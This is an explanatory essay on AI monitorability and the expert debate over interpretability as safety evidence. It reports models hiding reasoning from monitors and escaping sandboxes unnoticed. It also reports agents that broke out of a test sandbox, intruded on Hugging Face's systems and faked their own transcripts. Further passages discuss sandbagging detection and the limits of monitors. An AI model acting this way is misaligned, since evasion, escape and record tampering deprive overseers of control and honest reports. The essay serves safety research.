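Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning silently, and some changes in architecture also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, could increase a model's control over the text it writes, as could training on text produced by other models. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for how well monitors perform. But they result from the ordinary methods for making models more capable, so developers can't avoid the problem just by avoiding unusual techniques.

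#### AISI's findings of December 2026

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI researchers tracked monitorability in models before release and found that many of its underlying properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

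凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in normal use.

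In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. If it made an attempt in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The experiment is weak evidence of how often a released model would escape, because the researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. It matters for assurance because watching actions is the usual fallback when a monitor can learn nothing from a model's text, and this fallback is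 getting weaker too.

Models also adjust to being observed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Argon was less monitorable than previous versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's agents had tried to alter their own run records, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

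Monitoring still works best when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. In May, Taylor and colleagues at AISI had already called white-box interpretability methods "a promising backstop", but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Tools more advanced than simple probes were still experimental.

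#### An investigation without activations

An incident in July 2026 shows how small a part interpretability can play in investigating what a model did. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) notes in a personal blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report, and Henry found that they were also absent from OpenAI's 51-page report.

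The transcripts were useful but not fully reliable. The agents had researched how to alter their own records, and METR judged that they had successfully faked passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI's current monitoring of written reasoning was not running at the time, but the company stated that it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

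In principle, investigators can recompute activations later by feeding a saved transcript back into the same model. METR could not do this because it had no way to query the main model. Even with access, recomputing would not recover the original activations if parts of the transcript had been faked, because a model produces different activations when it reads altered text. Saving activations as they arise avoids both problems but takes far more space than saving text. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a million tokens would fill about 377 gigabytes at two bytes per number, while the text would fit in a few megabytes. Saving only a probe's scores would take far less space than saving activations, but the developer would have to decide before the incident what the probe should detect.

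### What a safety case would need

In a safety case, internal evidence has to support a particular premise. Suppose a developer argues that a model can't help a novice build a weapon because it failed the relevant tests. This argument depends on the premise that the model did its best. A probe that finds no sign of sandbagging could support that premise, but the support is weaker the more often the probe misses sandbagging.

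AISI's exercise included four sandbagging models, two in the practice round and two in the final. If a method had caught all four, the highest miss rate compatible with that perfect record, at 95% confidence, would still be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 53\%$$

The method would have to catch 29 planted sandbagging models in a row to show that its miss rate is below 10%, and clear 29 harmless models in a row to show the same for its false positive rate. Taylor and colleagues say their ten models and single blue team can't support statistical guarantees.

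Testing more models with planted faults would narrow these ranges, but only for similar faults. Jordan Taylor, the lead author of both studies, writes in a personal note on *Loss of Oversight* that faults a model is unaware of are usually much harder to catch. Reading the chain of thought and running a deception probe both depend on the model representing what it is doing. If it doesn't, both methods may miss the same fault, and treating them as independent layers in a safety case would overstate the strength of that case.

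The developer also has to specify in advance which internal findings would invalidate the argument. For example, it might commit to disregarding a set of behavioural tests if, in more than a certain share of them, the model's activations represented the situation as a possible test but its output did not mention this.

OpenAI's description of its own safety cases gives interpretability no such role. The company calls monitorability "a core pillar" of them. It says a monitor could examine activations as well as actions, but that it has so far also relied on the chain of thought. The paper that describes this reliance also predicts that the chain of thought will become less informative. As it does, OpenAI's argument for safety will need other support. Activation monitors are one candidate, but AISI's blue team had such monitors, and they pointed to a real sandbagger when the team recommended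 Cedar for release.

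## How the experts disagreed about near-term usefulness

Contributors to the International AI Safety Report have disagreed about the near-term usefulness of interpretability since the first edition, but no edition names the people on either side. A supporter of interpretability might say that AISI's blue team should have trusted its probes, while a sceptic might answer that a tool auditors don't trust enough to act on isn't useful yet.

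### What the editions record

In May 2024, Bengio and the writing group wrote that it was "debated" whether current interpretability techniques could help with rigorous assessments of models. They noted that interpretations had helped researchers attack models, discover irrelevant patterns that a model relied on, and show where models fail to recall facts. But they also noted that different techniques often gave conflicting explanations of a model's actions.

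They also cited a survey of dozens of companies' explanation tools. Developers used many of these tools while building models, but the tools rarely gave end users the transparency policymakers had hoped for. Usefulness therefore depends partly on the user. A tool that helps the bank's engineers find out why the assistant leaked a balance may be worth having even if it can't give the customer a satisfactory explanation.

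Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the first reports had to acknowledge where and why experts disagreed. Members of the advisory panel could ask for their differing views to be noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't mention this option for the writers or the senior advisers, and they give the Chair the final decision on wording.

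The "Differing views" page of the May 2024 report includes the views of only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He thought the report's tone was too negative and might suggest to policymakers that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also asked for more on AI's effects on society and on human rights assessments. He did not mention interpretability, but the lack of a recorded objection is weak evidence that the experts agreed about it, because the researchers with the strongest views on the subject were mostly writers and advisers rather than panel members.

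The two later editions list no page of differing views in their tables of contents, and their main passages on interpretability note no dissent. In January 2025, Bengio and the other contributors acknowledged disagreements only in general terms. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported a debate about the promise of interpretability and formal verification, again without naming anyone. Readers therefore have to reconstruct the dispute from what contributors published elsewhere under their own names. These publications show what each person argued in public, but not what anyone said about the drafts.

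### Contributors' own arguments

Six contributors have published arguments that bear on the question. Their roles in the Report were:

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Stephen Casper | Writing group | Writing group | Writing group |
| David Dalrymple | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | |
| Sayash Kapoor | | Writing group | Writing group |
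| Arvind Narayanan | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |

#### Casper: useful results on practical tasks

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of blog posts he began in 2023, the MIT researcher Casper argued that an interpretability tool should help people do something they need to do, and that an appealing explanation isn't enough. The report's May 2024 edition applies a similar test, though it doesn't identify who drafted the passage.

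Casper can hold this standard and still support looking inside models. In the February 2026 table of safeguards, Bengio and colleagues cite two papers he co-wrote in the row on monitoring internal computations. They cite *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) among their sources for the claim that such monitoring can be efficient, and *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) for the warning that current methods lack robustness. Both claims can be true, because the second paper concerns attackers who disguise the activations.

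Researchers can most easily run a practical test on tasks where they already know the right answer, but the case for interpretability is strongest on tasks where nobody knows it, such as checking whether a model may be hiding a goal. A tool could therefore fail Casper's test on the available tasks and still be worth developing for the others. But supporters could use the same argument to defend any tool that never works, so they need to say which result would change their minds.

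#### Dalrymple, Russell and Bengio: safety without reading internals

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Russell, Bengio and colleagues proposed that developers use a mathematical description of the world to prove that a system's outputs are safe. This kind of safety would not depend on understanding the network.

Part of the motivation is distrust of testing. Bengio and Russell also co-wrote *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 paper in *Science* that argues developers can't safely test a sufficiently capable AI that plans over long periods. The January 2025 edition reports a similar argument about agents that can tell tests from real use.

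Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from almost the same premise but argues that researchers should look inside the model. He compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The disagreement is about whether it is more feasible to read a very large network or to write an accurate description of the world and of what counts as harm, though nobody has managed either for a general-purpose chatbot.

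Although Bengio has the final say on the Report's wording, the February 2026 edition doesn't promote his preferred approach. It lists the limits of safety proofs alongside those of interpretability. That edition's table of safeguards has a single row for interpretability and safety verification. The row cites only *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for the claim that these tools enable higher-confidence assurances. Its only source for the claim that current methods are "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice" is AxBench, the comparison in which prompting steered models better than sparse autoencoders did.

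The phrase "rarely competitive" therefore probably refers to comparisons with simpler methods, not to models that perform worse because they were designed to be easy to understand. The row also cites a proposal that mostly does without interpretability as a reason for hope about interpretability. Its reason for doubting verification is an experiment that didn't involve verification. The main text is more careful, discussing the two approaches in separate paragraphs and citing other work on interpretability. A policymaker who reads only the table could easily conclude that evidence for one approach applies to the other.

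#### Narayanan and Kapoor: safety depends on more than the model

Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, question whether the model is the right thing to examine. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that whether an output is harmful depends largely on context that the model often can't see. For example, a phishing email may read just like a legitimate marketing email because the harmful part is the page it links to. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

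The February 2026 edition contains a similar example. A user asks about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats, and the answer could help either a defence planner or an attacker. If both type the same words, the model's activations are the same, so no probe could tell them apart from that prompt alone. A company would need other information, such as who the user is or what they have asked before.

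The same problem arises if the bank's records wrongly list a customer's former husband as a holder of her account. An assistant that follows every rule about account holders will tell him her balance, and a complete explanation of the network would reveal no fault in it.

This is a strong argument against treating a clean internal examination as proof that a product is safe. It is weaker when the worry is that a model conceals its abilities or pursues its own goal, because either would be a property of the model itself. Even then, the amount of harm would depend on what the bank let the assistant do.

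### What contributors endorsed together

People on different sides of this debate co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what the field still has to solve. They include Casper, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Max Tegmark (a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*) and Atticus Geiger (a co-author of AxBench). They agreed that progress could provide greater assurance about how AI systems behave, but that many of the practical benefits would come only after researchers had solved these problems.

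*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is broader. Bengio, Russell and Casper are among its authors, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* dates it to 8 May 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an expert-led initiative by scientists from multiple countries that sets priorities for research on assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them. It takes a defence-in-depth approach, so a method can deserve funding even if it isn't sufficient by itself.

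Neither document settles how useful interpretability is now. People who think the tools nearly work and people who think they mostly fail can both sign a list of research priorities, since both want more research. The February 2026 edition doesn't cite the Singapore Consensus in its main passages on interpretability, which is reasonable because agreement on research priorities doesn't show which methods work.

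Some contributors are also hard to place in one camp. In 2025 Bengio co-wrote *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, whose title warns against treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its behaviour. The same year, he co-wrote the position paper that urged developers to invest in monitoring that reasoning. These positions are consistent if written reasoning can help people catch problems without explaining how the model works.

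### Amodei's goal and Nanda's doubts

Amodei and Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, hold two of the best-known positions. Neither is listed as a contributor to the Report, but their employers reviewed drafts of both full editions. Bengio had kept companies out of the May 2024 edition to avoid conflicts of interest.

#### A checkup for models

Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

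He based his optimism on recent progress in finding features, tracing computations and auditing models with planted faults. In Anthropic's audit exercise, several teams found the fault, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is evidence that the tools can help, though the exercise did not measure false alarms.

His figures also show how much work remained. He wrote that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The features found would then be about 3% of the total. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, which would be closer to 1%.

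Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or a vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would treat a model and then scan it again. He warns that they should use such scans sparingly during training and be very hesitant to train a model directly on the results, because otherwise the scan would stop being an independent check.

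A simple calculation shows why this matters even if nobody trains on the results. Suppose a scan finds 90% of hidden faults and never raises a false alarm. If 20% of training runs produce a fault, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of having one. But suppose the company's training method produces a fault in 90% of runs, and the company keeps training new models until one passes. The chance that this model has a hidden fault is

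$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 47\%$$

An outsider who learned only that the final model had passed could not tell how weak the evidence was, so an auditor should ask how many earlier versions failed.

Amodei did not think governments should mandate such scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. This gives the company a reason both to invest in the work and to present it favourably.

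Since then, Anthropic has published internal evidence about several of its models. Most of it helped the company interpret problems that behavioural tests had already exposed, or judge how far to trust those tests. This evidence does not show that interpretability detects most problems by itself. It would also be hard to establish that the company had met its goal, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so the share that a method finds can't be calculated.

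#### One layer among several

Nanda (2025), writing in a personal capacity, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he did not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He still considered interpretability worth investing in as one layer of defence.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues against the idea that interpretability is the only right way to detect deception. He attributes this idea to people who demand rigour from black-box methods but not from interpretability. An evaluator who distrusts a model's answers because the model may be lying should also ask how often a probe misses lies. Nanda recommends combining methods. For example, an evaluator might examine a model's internals and also fine-tune it to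 be more forthcoming, or set up situations that tempt it to reveal its intentions.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed out that researchers may need to convince other people that they have found deception, as well as find it. Amodei similarly wrote that interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of danger. A method that misses many cases could still be valuable for this purpose if its positive findings were convincing. AISI's exercise suggests that convincing others is also difficult, because the blue team struggled to explain its probe scores to a referee.

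In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. According to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a model wasn't being deceptive, but he didn't think anything else could either. He did not want people to respond by giving up on the field or sharply cutting investment in it. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said more starkly that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead".

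By December 2025 Nanda had changed his team's priorities accordingly. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work that researchers can validate on current models. The team would use proxy tasks with objective measures of success and a clear link to a safety goal. Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simply steering the activations had worked better than complex methods. This brought his team's approach close to the standard Casper had proposed.

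### Facts, standards of proof and time

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The main factual question is how much seeing a model's internals helps auditors who can already question the model and, in some cases, train it further. Amodei's example shows that some successful teams used tools for inspecting internals, but not that they would have failed without them, and AISI's exercise had only one blue team.

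A larger experiment could answer this question. Suppose auditors find 60% of planted faults without access to activations and 80% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.8 - 0.6)^2} \approx 78$$

independent audits of each kind. AISI's exercise had ten models in total. Until somebody runs something much larger, informed people can look at the same small experiments and reasonably disagree.

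More evidence would not settle disagreements about the standard of proof. Casper asks whether a tool helps with a practical task, while Amodei's goal is to detect most problems reliably. Nanda doubts that any current approach will achieve high reliability for superintelligent systems, and the authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* want a proof or a proven limit on the risk. A single tool could satisfy Casper and Amodei while confirming Nanda's doubts. If a scan finds each problem with a probability of 80%, it finds most problems. But if a model has ten problems and the scan's misses are independent, the chance of finding all ten is

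$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

How reliable the tool needs to be depends on what happens if it fails. For the bank, finding eight out of ten leaks before launch would be a great improvement, because it could fix those eight and limit the damage from the other two. The same scan would be far from adequate if a single undetected fault could cause a catastrophe. Much of the debate is therefore about how severe the risks are, which interpretability research cannot settle.

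Experts also disagreed about timing, since a promising method can still arrive too late. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before he expected a reliable interpretability scan. He suggested that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it on interpretability. By his dates, even the whole lead would not close the gap unless Anthropic met its earlier goal or powerful AI took longer to arrive. He still thought partial progress would help, since each advance makes some problems easier to diagnose.

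Nanda's doubts concern superintelligent systems, so they don't rule out interpretability being useful on weaker models. He told 80,000 Hours that if people get the early stages right, they can be "pretty confident this system isn't sabotaging us". Today's tools, though imperfect, could therefore be used to check the models that already help developers build the next ones. A probe can help developers decide whether to trust those models if they have measured its error rate on the kind of sabotage they fear, while methods that might work in 2035 would come too late for that decision.
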